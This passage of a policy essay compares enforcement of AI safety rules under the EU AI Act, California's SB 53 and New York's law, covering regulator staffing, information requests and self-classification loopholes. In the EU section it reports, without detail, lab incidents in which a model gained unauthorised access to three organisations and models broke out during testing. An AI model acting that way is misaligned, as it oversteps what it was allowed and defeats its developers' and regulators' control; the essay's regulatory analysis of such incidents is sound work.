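The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations a year earlier, so the unit probably has less than one person per model in the most capable class. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The amended act promises the office "adequate resources" but gives no figure and makes the promise subject to the ordinary budget process.

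The office used its powers within weeks. In late August, it sent formal requests for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

The AI Office questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules' limits. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office sent the questions after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

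As an early step, the Commission can request information without opening the formal proceedings that may lead to a fine. It may also face a dispute over definitions before it gets that far. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents at all. Part of the difficulty is probably that many of the act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, whereas these models were being tested when they broke out, and at least one of OpenAI's had not been released. If the Commission published its reasoning, even in a case that it closed without a fine, other companies would learn which incidents it thinks the act covers.

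### Enforcement in California and New York

SB 53 has no equivalent of most of these checks. A developer that concludes its training compute is below 10^26 operations, or its revenue is below $500 million, doesn't have to record its reasoning or tell anyone. No agency can reclassify it. To penalize a developer for misclassifying itself, the Attorney General would have to suspect it, obtain the evidence and persuade a court. Legislators cut the penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed.

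The Attorney General's information comes mainly from companies that accept they are covered, and from their staff. The legislature narrowed even these sources. It removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, and it took contractors out of the act's whistleblower protections, although an outside tester may be the first to notice that a company's account of its model is wrong. From January 2027, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on what employees and developers have told them, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. Readers will learn how many incidents were reported, but they won't be able to tell which companies reported none because they considered themselves exempt.

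The state can act forcefully when the danger is already public, as it did when it sued OpenAI after an attack that the company had disclosed. If a company quietly misclassified itself, the Attorney General would have no such disclosure to act on.

New York's law should be easier to enforce once it takes effect in January, because a regulator will supervise it. But a company that thinks it falls outside the definition will file nothing, like the employers that publish no audit under New York City's hiring law. Both states could borrow the EU's idea of registering companies that claim to be exempt. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations would file one page with its compute total, how it counted, and its revenue including affiliates. Few companies would have to file, and one that lied about its figures would be much easier to punish than one that classified itself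 in a debatable way.
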